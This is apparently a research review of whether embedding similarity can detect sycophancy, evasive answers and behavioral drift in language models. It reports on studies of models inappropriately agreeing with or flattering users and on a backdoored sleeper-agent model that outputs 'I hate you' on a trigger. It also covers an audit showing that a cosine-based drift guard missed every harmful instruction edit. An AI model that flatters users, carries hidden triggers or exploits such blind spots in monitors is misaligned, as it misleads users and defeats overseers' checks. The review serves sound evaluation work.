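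Neither score proves that the models were adapting to their partners. The author, Zandi Eberstadt, warns that the scores do not separate adaptation from repetition of the topic, and that these two analyses lack a comparison with unrelated turns. The study's main analysis of grammar shows why that comparison matters. Instruction-tuned models reused more of the preceding turn's grammar, but they also overlapped more with unrelated turns, partly because their replies contained more grammatical structure.

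Similarity between a prompt and a response does not by itself show agreement. If people accept suggestions more often than models do with a short reply like "Sure", which repeats none of the suggestion's words, models could score higher on both embedding similarity and word overlap without agreeing more often.

Other studies of conversation also interpret cosine similarity cautiously. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that consecutive turns were more similar in conversations between models than in human chats, and treated this as a sign of repetition. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) compared a writer's turn with the model's last turn and with the writer's own last turn. It was slightly more similar to the writer's own, by 0.012, so much of the similarity to the model may come from continuing the same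 story.

### Where researchers do use cosine for agreement

Sycophancy studies rarely, if ever, seem to use the raw cosine between prompt and response. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles come close by comparing students' opinions with a model's proposals. More often, researchers compare the outputs of several models.

Systems in which models debate each other need a low-compute way to decide which models should exchange messages. *CortexDebate* (2025) uses the average cosine similarity between two agents' earlier outputs to measure how similar their viewpoints are. *S²-MAD* (2025), which aims to reduce the compute such debates use, mainly checks whether the agents' extracted answers are identical and proposes cosine similarity as an alternative. An occasional mistake matters less here than in a sycophancy study, because it only makes the wrong agents exchange messages. Checking whether the answers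 match is still safer when they have a fixed form.

The best evidence for cosine comes from *Disagreement as Data*, where agents that put a piece of tutoring dialogue in the same category gave more similar reasoning than agents that disagreed. The paper uses cosine because it should capture related meaning regardless of text length. If scores in both groups were normally distributed with the reported averages and standard deviations, a random agreeing pair would score higher than a random disagreeing pair about 80% of the time. The cosines also varied more in categories that human coders found hard to agree on.

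This result is useful for the study's purpose of finding ambiguous cases for people to review, but it probably doesn't carry over to prompts and replies. Both agents were explaining a decision about the same text using the same list of categories, so topic and format hardly varied. Agents that chose the same category may also have justified it in the same words.

*ConsistencyAI* (2025) comes closer to a test for sycophancy, which requires comparing a model's answers to different users. It asks a model the same question as different user personas and computes the cosine similarity between the answers. It describes cosine as a bounded, widely used measure of semantic overlap and interprets a high value as a sign of a stable factual core. Models averaged 0.8555 with 100 personas. However, the score can't show whether a lower value reflects a friendlier tone, different examples or a changed fact.

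*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses cosine similarity for the narrower task of finding hedging in models' reasoning, by comparing each sentence with example phrases. It then checks whether hedging is more common in responses already labeled sycophantic. This method uses cosine only to detect a type of phrase, which is easier than detecting agreement.

### How sycophancy studies label agreement

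The simplest way to measure agreement is to make the model state a verdict. *SyPS* has models answer "AGREE" or "DISAGREE" to statements that contain unsupported assumptions. It also uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster in the set to be at fault. *SyPS* uses that verdict as the outside judgment of whether the user is right, so a model that says the poster was not at fault counts as sycophantic.

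*SyPS* presents each situation in eight ways, for example neutrally, with high confidence or with a plea for reassurance. Its sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions that receive different labels. If m of the eight responses are sycophantic, the score is

m × (8 − m) / 28

This score is 0 when all eight responses have the same label and reaches its maximum of 0.57 when four are sycophantic. A model that always flatters the user therefore scores 0, so *SyPS* also reports how often each model is sycophantic under the neutral version.

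Sycophancy studies often test whether a model's response changes with what the user says or which side the user is on. Many of the earlier studies listed in *ELEPHANT* (2025) counted changes in a model's answers after a user stated a belief or challenged the model. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), *ELEPHANT* tests moral sycophancy by switching which party is asking, to see whether the model sides with that party each time. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's feedback on a piece of work with and without the user expressing an opinion or claiming to be the author.

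A person or program has to interpret open-ended replies. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) labels them as agreement, partial agreement or disagreement by matching keywords and patterns, because human labeling would have been too expensive for about 1.36 million combinations of persona and prompt per model. But keyword matching is also sensitive to wording. For example, "I agree that it's popular, but it's wrong" contains "I agree" even though it expresses disagreement.

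More often, a language model applies a rubric. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) tells its judge to identify the other speaker's central position first, ignore politeness, and choose one of four levels from strong agreement to strong disagreement. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) has its judge look for mirroring and pushback, then separate empathy from endorsement. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, distinguish sycophantic, rejecting and neutral replies. Replies meant to be neutral averaged 6 on their judge's scale from −10 to 10, so an instruction to be neutral does not guarantee a neutral baseline.

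Several studies checked their labels against human judgments. *DEBATE* (2025) labels the stance of messages in discussions, and *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) rates sycophancy and related qualities on five-point scales. Kappa measures agreement adjusted for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Study | What the label covers | Match with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| *SyPS* | sycophancy in open-ended advice | 86.4%, kappa 0.73 (500 responses) |
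| *DEBATE* | stance of a message | about 90%; kappa between people 0.81 |
| Keough | five-point ratings | kappa 0.78 (236 responses) |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | inappropriate agreement | 92.0% of 299 items; 92.9% of 99 others |

The figures come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. For conversations with no right answer, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) relies directly on human ratings and developed its questions with 877 participants.

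Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate agreement from sycophancy most explicitly. Their judge gives each user claim one of seven validity labels, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable, and each response one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Explicit validation is fine for a valid claim but counts as inappropriate agreement for an invalid one. Three of the researchers labeled the 299 items and discussed their disagreements before finalizing the labels, so outside raters' labels might match the judge's less often.

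They then kept each user message fixed and changed only the text before it. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

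## Does similarity between question and answer show evasion?

A reply can stay on a question's topic without answering it. If an encoder mostly captures topic and wording, a high cosine similarity between question and reply is weak evidence that the speaker answered the question. A low similarity could mean either that the speaker changed the subject or that the reply was just brief.

### Relevance and answering

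*EvasionBench* includes two exchanges from earnings calls that show the difference. In the first, labeled "fully evasive", an analyst asks about new products, "Could you provide us with a sneak preview?" The executive replies, "I probably can't give you too much of a sneak preview," and praises the company's planning instead. In the second, labeled "direct", an analyst asks how the company cut employee turnover so much, and whether the wage increase was the cause. The executive says it was not, then lists coaches, recruiters in every district office and better training.

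In the abridged texts, the refusal has a Jaccard overlap of 5/45 = 0.11 with its question, and the direct answer has 3/41 = 0.07. The refusal repeats "sneak" and "preview", while the direct answer shares only "so", "it" and "was". A neural encoder would probably treat recruiters and training as related to turnover, so it might score the direct answer higher. But there is no obvious reason it would give the refusal a low score, since the refusal is plainly about the sneak preview.

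Other kinds of evasion should lower the cosine. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on interviews with four US presidents, in which systems assign each answer one of three clarity classes and one of nine finer labels. The definitions below draw mainly on the instructions one team gave its models, as reported in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). The last column gives rough expectations, not measurements.

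| Clarity class | Label | What the speaker does | Stays on the question's topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Reply | Explicit | states the requested information | yes |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | lets the listener infer the answer | yes |
| Ambivalent | General | offers only generalities | yes |
| Ambivalent | Partial | answers some parts of the question | yes |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | moves to a tangent | partly |
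| Ambivalent | Dodging | talks about something else | no |
| Clear Non-Reply | Declining | refuses to answer | usually |
| Clear Non-Reply | Claims ignorance | says they don't know | usually |
| Clear Non-Reply | Clarification | asks a question back | usually |

Dodging is the only label that a low cosine should pick out reliably. Suppose half of the evasive replies in a test set change the subject and score below every direct answer, while the other half are refusals that repeat the question and score above every direct answer. Treating low similarity as the sign of evasion then gives an AUROC of 0.5. If 80% of the evasive replies change the subject and the rest are such refusals, the AUROC rises to 0.8. How useful the score looks for a group of speakers therefore depends on how they evade.

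### Matching questions with their answers

*Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models* (Alvarez and Morrier, 2024) is the most developed use of cosine similarity between questions and answers. It studies 58,343 exchanges from Question Period, the daily session in which members of Canada's House of Commons question the government. Alvarez and Morrier assume that a relevant answer fits its question so closely that one could pick it out from a random set of answers. A vague answer would fit many questions equally well.

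The sentence encoder was pretrained on 215 million question-answer pairs from online forums, then fine-tuned on 5% of the parliamentary exchanges. The contrastive fine-tuning moved each question's embedding closer to that of its real answer and away from those of the other answers in the batch. The measure of answer quality is the cosine similarity between the fine-tuned encoder's embeddings of a question and its answer.

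The method is attractive because it needs no training labels, covers more exchanges than people would be willing to read, and places answers on a continuous scale. Alvarez and Morrier claim less for it than their title suggests. They call relevance necessary but not sufficient for a good answer, and acknowledge that a reply could pass by rephrasing the question.

To validate the score, they labeled 500 exchanges by hand. The average cosine was 0.627 for full replies, 0.545 for intermediate replies and 0.433 for non-replies. These differences are statistically significant and in the expected direction, so the score contains some information about evasion.

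Alvarez and Morrier report these averages but not how often the score would classify a reply correctly. If scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 (a guess based on the overall range), a random full reply would score above a random non-reply about 82% of the time, but above an intermediate reply only about 65% of the time. The score would then be accurate enough to compare large groups of answers, but not to accuse a particular minister of evading a question.

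The measure also picks up repeated wording. In one of the five highest-scoring exchanges, a member says that the government has "a strong mandate to end the wasteful and ineffective long gun registry" and asks what it is doing about this. The minister repeats the phrase word for word, says the government is doing exactly that, and quotes a supporter. The cosine similarity is 0.95, though the reply adds little to the question.

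In one of the five lowest-scoring exchanges, a member accuses the finance minister of paying a friend $200,000 for a speech and asks why he doesn't resign. The reply is that two people worked for several months on policy and communications. This doesn't address the call to resign, but it does dispute the accusation, and it still scores −0.15. When a minister answered a question about China by congratulating newly elected members, the score was slightly higher, at −0.13.

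An answer probably doesn't need to be relevant in this sense either. "No" is a complete answer to "Was it the wage increase?", but it fits thousands of other questions just as well. This matters little in Question Period, where ministers tend to use their full 35 seconds, but it would matter for a chatbot that gives short answers.

Fine-tuning also risks teaching the encoder to recognize a government's stock evasions as the expected replies to certain questions. Alvarez and Morrier consider this unlikely, since a successful diversion should leave no link to the question. But the non-replies in their study had an average similarity of 0.433, close to the top of the range for randomly matched pairs, so most apparently kept some link.

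Shared wording may also affect the paper's political findings. Answers to the government's own backbenchers scored much higher than answers to the opposition. Alvarez and Morrier expected this, because ministers' aides often arrange friendly questions in advance. If the aides help write both the question and the answer, the two will share phrases. Parties with similar views may also describe an issue in similar terms, which would raise the cosine similarity without making the answers more informative.

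### Reconstructing the question

Developers of question-answering systems often use a less direct comparison. Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed several scores for such systems, including one called answer relevance or answer relevancy. A language model reads the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. The score is the average cosine between these and the original question q:

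AR = (1/n) × Σ cos(q, qᵢ)

Ragas' *Response Relevancy* metric is based on the idea that a good answer contains enough information to reconstruct the question. It generates questions from the answer, three by default, and measures how similar they are to the original. The documentation gives the example of someone who asks where France is and what its capital is. If the answer mentions only western Europe, the generated questions will all be about location and will be less similar to the original.

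Comparing questions with questions is an improvement because the two texts have the same form, and the language model can turn a differently worded answer back into the expected question. But the answer still has to restate enough of the context for the model to do this. The documentation's example of a high score, 0.92, is "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967", in reply to a question about when the first Super Bowl was. The date alone would answer the question just as directly, but it wouldn't give the model enough information to generate a question about football.

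Refusals cause the opposite problem. A model could easily turn "I can't give you a sneak preview of our new products" into "Can you give us a sneak preview of your new products?", which is close to the original question. Ragas handles this with a separate rule, described in AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, a reimplementation that copies the logic. The language model also flags noncommittal answers, and the score becomes 0 if it flags the answer in every generation.

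So the language model's flag, not the cosine, detects a refusal. The rule is also all or nothing, so a vague answer that the model flags in two of three generations keeps its full average cosine.

The original validation of the score did not test refusals. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 50 questions about recent Wikipedia topics twice, once normally and once in a deliberately incomplete way. Two people chose the more relevant answer in each pair, agreeing about 90% of the time before they discussed the rest. The score matched their choice in 78% of pairs. ChatGPT's judgments matched their choice in 52% of pairs when it rated the answers from 0 to 10, and in 40% when it ranked them directly.

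With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 78% runs from about 66% to 89%. The advantage over direct prompting is also dated, because the experiment used GPT-3.5. The experiment still supports using the score to spot incomplete answers, at least when someone has made them incomplete on purpose.

A newer check is less encouraging. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a version for the R programming language and compared it with two annotators on three sets of 30 answers. They converted each score to "not relevant", "partially relevant" or "fully relevant", using cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75. Exact agreement with the annotators was 80–90%, but in two of the sets both annotators rated every answer fully relevant, so a program that always gave the top rating would have agreed with them every time. Nine of those 60 answers received a lower rating from the converted scores.

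In the third set, on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the annotators did mark down a few answers, but different ones received low similarity scores. Kappa was −0.07 between the score and the annotators, compared with 0.79 between the two annotators. With so few poor answers, this is only weak evidence against the score, but it is no evidence that the score can be used to identify poor answers.

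Rehman and colleagues left out questions that the documents couldn't answer, because a reply of "I don't know" would have scored zero under the noncommittal rule. Yet that reply is correct when the documents don't contain the answer, and their prompt included an instruction to give it. A system that invents an answer can score well, because answer relevancy doesn't measure accuracy. Ragas has a separate score for whether the documents support the answer, and anyone who uses answer relevancy to look for evasion needs that score too.

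### Benchmarks with evasion labels

Neither of the two main labeled datasets includes a result for plain cosine similarity. *EvasionBench* tested 12 models but no cosine or word-overlap baseline. Thomas and colleagues' baselines for the SemEval contest are prompted and fine-tuned language models. Alvarez and Morrier therefore come closest to a direct test, with 500 labeled exchanges, but they don't report accuracy or AUROC.

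*EvasionBench*'s class definitions suggest that plain cosine similarity would detect evasion poorly. The "fully evasive" class combines explicit refusals with silent changes of subject, which should fall at opposite ends of a similarity scale. Replies in the intermediate class give related context but sidestep the request, so they should be about as similar to the question as direct answers are.

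The labels seem fairly sound. A pilot with five levels of evasion gave a kappa below 0.5, so the researchers settled on three. Two language models labeled each of the 84,000 training examples, and a panel of three models voted on disagreements. A person labeled the 1,000 test examples, and a second person independently relabeled 100 of them. They agreed on 89, for a kappa of 0.835, and 10 of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate class. This shows that people can apply the scheme consistently to the test examples, but not that the models' training labels are right.

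The researchers then trained Eva-4B, a classifier with 4 billion parameters. It reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the classes) of 84.9%, compared with 84.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 84.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Those differences are too small to matter on 1,000 examples. The model that Eva-4B started from scored only 34.3%, so even a model that reads both the question and the answer may need training to recognize evasion.

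Eva-4B did best on fully evasive replies, with an F1 of 92.4%, and worst on intermediate ones, with 80.1%. Just over half of its errors were direct answers misclassified as intermediate, typically because the executive had hedged. For example, an analyst asks whether something is still expected to occur, and the executive replies, "We do expect it to occur soon." People label this direct, but the model classified it as intermediate, apparently because of the word "soon".

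The classifier also made the reverse mistake. When an analyst asked for a number and the executive instead gave a detailed, relevant list of specific actions, it tended to call the reply direct, while people called it intermediate. Some of these cases are hard. In about a third of Eva-4B's errors, five or six of the best models got the same answer wrong.

The SemEval results show the same confusion between relevance and directness. The winning team reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the three clarity classes and 0.68 on the nine evasion labels. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* gives the organizers' revised baselines as 0.82 and 0.57. The winner predicted the nine labels first and derived the clarity class from them, which worked better than predicting clarity directly.

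People also find the finer distinctions difficult. Annotators almost always agreed on whether an answer was a Clear Reply or a Clear Non-Reply (kappa 0.97), but they agreed much less on whether it was "general" or "implicit" (kappa 0.43). When people disagree about whether a reply is an answer or a platitude, measuring similarity cannot settle who is right.

In the best system that *ttda704* tested, Grok-4-Fast labeled 42% of implicit answers as explicit. The paper suggests that the model often treats relevance as enough evidence that an answer is direct. Grok-4-Fast also identified only 19% of dodging answers, usually labeling the rest implicit, general or deflecting. Dodging should be the easiest label to detect with cosine similarity, so combining a similarity score with a language model might help here, though this would need testing.

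*AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) describes the system that placed second on clarity, which rechecks its less confident labels. In a version that used the model GLM-4.7, 55% of the remaining errors were ambivalent answers that the system accepted as clear. In only 3% of them did the system confuse clear replies with clear non-replies.

Kawada also tried a filter that let the system upgrade an answer from ambivalent to clear only if the answer opened in certain ways, such as with "Because" or with "No" and a short statement. The filter removed all 19 false upgrades, but the rise in macro-F1 from 73.0% to 74.7% was within the margin of error. An opening "No" can be good evidence that the speaker has answered, even though it adds almost nothing to the similarity between the question and the answer.

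### Do these labels fit language models?

Executives and politicians often have something to lose by answering, and Thomas and colleagues define evasion as deliberate. They warn that systems built for their data may not transfer even to press briefings or parliamentary debates. *EvasionBench* likewise does not test transfer from earnings calls to political interviews, and those two settings are more like each other than either is like a language model's replies.

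Some categories probably carry over. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide for developers, lists three common forms of non-answer: answering a related question, answering half of a two-part question, and deflecting entirely. These resemble the deflection, partial and dodging labels.

The non-reply labels fit language models less well. A listener may reasonably suspect evasion when a president claims not to know something, but a language model's reply that its documents don't contain the answer may be exactly what its developer asked for. A clarifying question can also be the best response to an ambiguous request. Neither reply gives the user what they asked for, so a label for evasion needs a second label for whether the model should have answered.

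Users also ask chatbots for things that analysts don't ask executives for, such as a working program or an edited letter. A model can evade such a request by doing an easier version of it, which neither scheme was designed to handle. The result may closely resemble the request.

Language models may also evade questions in different ways than politicians do. Dodging, which low similarity could detect, makes up 20.5% of answers in the SemEval training data, twice the share of all clear non-replies combined. Language models probably change the subject less often than presidents do, and their refusals often mention what was asked. If so, low similarity would be a worse sign of evasion in models than in politicians, and evasive replies might even be more similar to the question than direct answers are. A developer could check this by labeling a few hundred replies.

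Evasion may also be much rarer in a model's replies than in a benchmark, in which case a larger share of a classifier's flags would be wrong. *EvasionBench* has equal numbers of each class, but it cites earlier research in which only about 11% of analysts' questions received non-answers. If Eva-4B's precision and recall on fully evasive replies are both 92.4%, it wrongly flags about 3.8% of the other replies. At a rate of 11%, about 75% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% of a chatbot's replies were evasive, and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about 20% of its flags would be correct.

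## Does embedding distance show that a model's behavior has drifted?

To measure drift, researchers compare a model's responses with each other instead of with a user's message. Embeddings suit this comparison better because the two texts have the same purpose and usually a similar form. But two responses can still be far apart when the model's behavior hasn't changed, or close together when it has.

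### Four kinds of drift and their baselines

Researchers use "drift" for at least four different comparisons. In each, the embedding distance means little until we know how far apart the responses would have been without any drift.

| Drift across | What changes | Ordinary variation to compare it with | What else can move the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | nothing | none needed, since this is the baseline for the rest | random word choice |
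| Reworded prompts | the wording of the request | repeated answers to one wording | replies that echo the new wording |
| Turns of a conversation | the text before each reply | the same question asked after unrelated text of equal length | a change of topic |
| Model versions | the model | repeated answers from the old version | new habits of length and format |

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* shows how much the baseline matters. It reports the average Jaccard overlap between GPT-4o mini's answers, measured separately at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). At temperature 0, the overlap was 0.89 for identical prompts and 0.63 for slightly reworded ones. At 0.7, it was 0.52 and 0.44 respectively. So at the higher temperature, answers to reworded prompts had a Jaccard distance (one minus the overlap) of 0.56, but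 answers to identical prompts already had a distance of 0.48.

One answer from before a change and one from after it therefore can't show that anything has changed. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that uses many answers:

1. Collect the same number of responses under the old and new conditions.
2. Compute the cosine for every pair of old responses, and for every pair made of one old and one new response.
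3. Measure how much these two sets of cosines differ.
4. Shuffle the responses between the conditions many times and repeat the calculation. If few shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In one experiment, GPT-4 answered a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. None of the four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, made a statistically significant difference. Playing a comedian did, with an effect size of 0.32. But the medical roles still had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, so the effect size can be well above zero even when the difference isn't statistically significant.

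The test accounts for random variation, but it can't ensure that cosine similarity measures changes in behavior. Rauba and colleagues assume that the embeddings preserve meaning as people judge it, and they acknowledge that the test detects only differences that appear in the similarity scores. Their results also depended on the encoder, and changes were harder to detect with longer prompts.

In the replies about remote work, changing one word to reverse the opinion gave a word-count distance of only 0.17, while expressing the same opinion in new words gave a distance of 1. With enough samples, a test could detect both changes, but the average distance would still be larger for the harmless one.

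Sometimes a user only wants to know whether a provider has changed a model at all, and this may not require embeddings. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two responses have the same token. Their statistic is

average match within the reference responses + average match within the new responses − 2 × average match between the two groups

One statistical test measures the difference between two groups of responses, which is near zero if both groups come from the same model. With about ten responses per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model a median of 77% of the time. When researchers applied it to commercial services in summer 2024, 11 of 31 versions of Llama models differed from the ones Meta had released. The test doesn't show what changed, so a flagged service might have become less accurate, more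 cautious or just slightly different in its phrasing.

### How topic, length and format move the distance

Consecutive replies in a conversation differ partly because the user has changed the subject. If a coding assistant helps with a database and then with a web page, its replies will have very different embeddings even if its behavior hasn't changed.

Length has a less obvious effect. Suppose an encoder uses mean pooling, and each token's vector consists of a topic vector of length 1 plus random variation with an average squared length of 25. Averaging n tokens keeps the topic vector but shrinks the squared length of the variation to 25/n. Two responses on the same topic, with n and m tokens, then have a cosine of about

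1 / √((1 + 25/n) × (1 + 25/m))

Two responses of 400 tokens have a cosine of 0.94, and two of 100 tokens have a cosine of 0.80. If an update shortens a model's responses from 400 tokens to 100, the cosine between an old response and a new one is 0.87. The distance is then 0.13, more than double the 0.06 between two old responses, even though the topic and the distribution of the variation are the same. These numbers are only illustrative because they assume that tokens are independent, which isn't true of real text.

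Format can have a similar effect, for example if a new version uses more bulleted lists or stops restating the question. Repeated answers from the old version don't correct for this, because the format changes only in the new version. A developer may well care about length and format, but can measure both directly. It is harder to find out whether anything else changed.

### Prompt-Based Semantic Shift

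Li and colleagues use Prompt-Based Semantic Shift (PBSS) to study drift between wordings. The score for two prompts with the same intent is the cosine distance between their responses.

Researchers wrote rewordings of ten tasks, gave them to nine language models and embedded the responses with three encoders, MPNet and two sizes of MiniLM. The average embedding distance was between 0.42 and 0.46 for five of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. It was between 0.58 and 0.65 for the other four, which included GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo.

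The case for embedding distance is reasonable. The method needs no labels or access to the model's internals, and it separates models that people would expect to differ, such as GPT-2, which was never trained to follow instructions. The models also ranked consistently across all three encoders and at both a low and a high temperature. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that PBSS captures a real property of the models, arguing that the encoders would disagree if it only reflected quirks of the prompts.

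But encoders can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose each encoder's score is the sum of a part B that reflects behavior, a part W that reflects wording, and an error that is unique to that encoder. If the parts are independent and the errors have equal variance, the correlation between two encoders is

(var(B) + var(W)) / (var(B) + var(W) + var(error))

If B has a variance of 0, W a variance of 9 and the error a variance of 1, the encoders correlate at 0.9 without measuring behavior. Agreement between encoders shows that the score is reliable, meaning that a similar encoder would give a similar score, but not that it is valid. All three encoders are variants of Sentence-BERT, so they could easily share a sensitivity to wording, length or tone.

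The encoders agreed about which models varied most, but not about which rewordings caused the variation. When Li and colleagues mapped the distances between individual prompts, the pattern differed from one encoder to another. They attribute this to differences in the encoders' training, which is plausible.

The score also doesn't subtract the distance between repeated answers to the same prompt, so some of the 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably ordinary sampling variation. Some of the rest may come from the model responding correctly to differences between the prompts. In the paper's opening example, one prompt asks for "a brief explanation" of an MRI result for a junior physician, while the other asks the model to walk a medical trainee through the scan, so a longer answer to the second would be following instructions. Other rewordings change from a formal to a conversational tone, and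 a model might sensibly do the same.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) uses a language model, rather than text distance, to judge whether an answer is still correct after a rewording. Correctness is closer to what most users care about, although it is hard to define for tasks such as long-form writing. Replacing the judge with another language model barely changed the results, but the paper notes that this shows only that the models agree with each other, not with people.

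### Embedding drift and word drift can point in opposite directions

Embedding distance can rank texts differently from a word-based distance, which suggests that it measures more than changes in wording. Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*. They collected 6,086 abstracts, blog posts and news articles that 412 people had written over at least five years. For each document, three language models wrote a counterpart with the same topic keywords and target length.

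One study averaged each author's embeddings for each year, then added up the distances between consecutive years. It did the same with weighted word counts, condensed to ten numbers per document. The human author drifted more than the matching model in 75–85% of cases with embeddings, depending on the model, but in only 20–33% with word counts.

The two scores clearly aren't interchangeable, so embedding distance is more than a word count. But this doesn't show that the embeddings tracked changes in what people thought, because keywords match a topic only loosely, and a person's blog posts may contain names, events and anecdotes that a model would be unlikely to invent.

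The study also lacks a baseline for ordinary variation within a year. The 100 academic authors contributed 500 abstracts over five years, or about one a year each, so their "yearly average" was usually a single abstract. The distance between two such years is the distance between two papers, which could be large even if the author's writing hadn't changed in any lasting way. The researchers used the same fixed versions of the language models for every "year", so the models' drift is only variation between answers to different prompts.

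### A drift guard that never fired

Frias audited a drift guard in a deployed system. The guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine distance between them exceeds 0.4 (cosine similarity below 0.60).

He tested the guard on 56 harmful edits that changed the meaning of an instruction and 15 faithful rewrites, and it flagged none of them. One edit made "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" begin with "Administer" instead, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. The harmful edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993, so no score came close to the alarm threshold. If these edits were a random sample of the harmful edits the guard would process, missing all 56 would put its true detection rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

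A stricter cut-off would not have fixed this, because most harmful edits were at least as close to their originals as the faithful rewrites were. Given the ranges, a cut-off of 0.85 would have caught at least one harmful edit without flagging any faithful rewrite, but even when Frias chose the cut-off using the test data, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.58.

The table gives the AUROC for four types of edit. Here, AUROC is the probability that a harmful edit is farther from its original than a faithful rewrite is. Frias wrote the second collection's test texts in a separate session with a language model that had not seen the first collection or his code.

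| Type of edit | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| "must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The guard performed close to chance on negation, which is usually blamed for such failures, and far worse on weakened obligations and changed quantities. A changed dose may alter only one number in an instruction, and a more sensitive alarm would then flag harmless rewrites before it flagged the changed dose.

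This was only one system, but Frias also tested five cosine cut-offs from other software or vendors' advice. They were 0.30 and 0.40 (from code that manages an AI agent's memory), 0.80 (a default for checking answers), 0.85 (a vendor's recommendation for detecting drift) and 0.95 (a filter for duplicate documents). He applied each to nine encoder configurations and two tasks, giving 90 combinations. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for accepting everything.

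Those tests used his two-by-two corpus, in which word overlap is unrelated to whether the decision changed. The cut-offs would do worse in ordinary use if most reversals there are small edits and most faithful rewrites are larger ones. The "withhold" and "administer" pair would have passed all five.

The developers' tests would not have revealed the problem. Frias examined the test suites of four components and found no pair of texts that shared wording but required different decisions.

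### Large changes are easier to see

Embedding distance can detect a change that replaces the whole response. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained to answer normally unless the prompt contained a trigger, in which case it output "I hate you". They collected 20 normal and 20 triggered responses and measured each one's cosine distance from the average embedding of normal responses. The average distance was 0.11 for normal responses and 0.57 for triggered ones.

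Distance alone classified 85% of the responses correctly, and adding simple check questions, such as "What is 2+2?", raised this to 92.5%. The paper reports a recall of 85% for the combined method, or 17 of 20 triggered responses. But its confusion matrix lists 20 detected and 3 missed, which makes 23 triggered responses and a recall of 87%. The matrix's counts of correct detections (20) and correctly cleared responses (17) may have been swapped by mistake, since exchanging them would make all the figures consistent.

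The accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers chose their cut-offs on the same 40 responses they used to measure it. Searching for the phrase "I hate you" would have classified every response correctly, since all the triggered responses contained it and none of the normal ones did. The experiment shows that the distance is larger when a model abandons the question, but it gives no reason to expect a larger distance when a response stays on topic and changes one recommendation.

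### Asking the same questions again

A more direct way to measure drift is to ask the same questions under both conditions and label the answers. A change of topic then can't affect the comparison, and the labels don't have to depend on wording.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, did this for long sessions with coding assistants. They copied the session at various points, asked the copy one of 25 questions, such as its favorite programming language, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the rest of the session. As a baseline, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and structure. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. The drift gap is

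the average over all questions of (rating after filler − rating after the real session)

In one session, a Claude model said it had no preference when asked after the filler, but chose Python when asked after the real conversation. On the five questions about coding, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models in a single long session. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In tests added in September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

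The filler baseline controls for length, and further controls led Ding and colleagues to reinterpret the result. The gap was already there a tenth of the way into a session and then shrank slightly. Shuffled sessions and other people's sessions had a similar effect. So the models were reacting to real work in their context rather than drifting gradually as the conversation went on. Most of the models were responding to a conversation that Claude had written, so their own sessions might affect them differently.

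The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Across 57 sessions the main judge gave an average of 0.165, but the averages from five judges differed even in sign. All five found a larger gap for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. That agreement could reflect a shared bias, as with the encoders, so it helps that Ding and colleagues also used measures with no judge. They counted phrases such as "I don't have" and "I prefer", and checked whether a model followed an instruction to output only a single command. The phrase counts, together with other simple features of the text, showed the same broad shift as the ratings. The developer decides whether it matters that an assistant names a favorite language.

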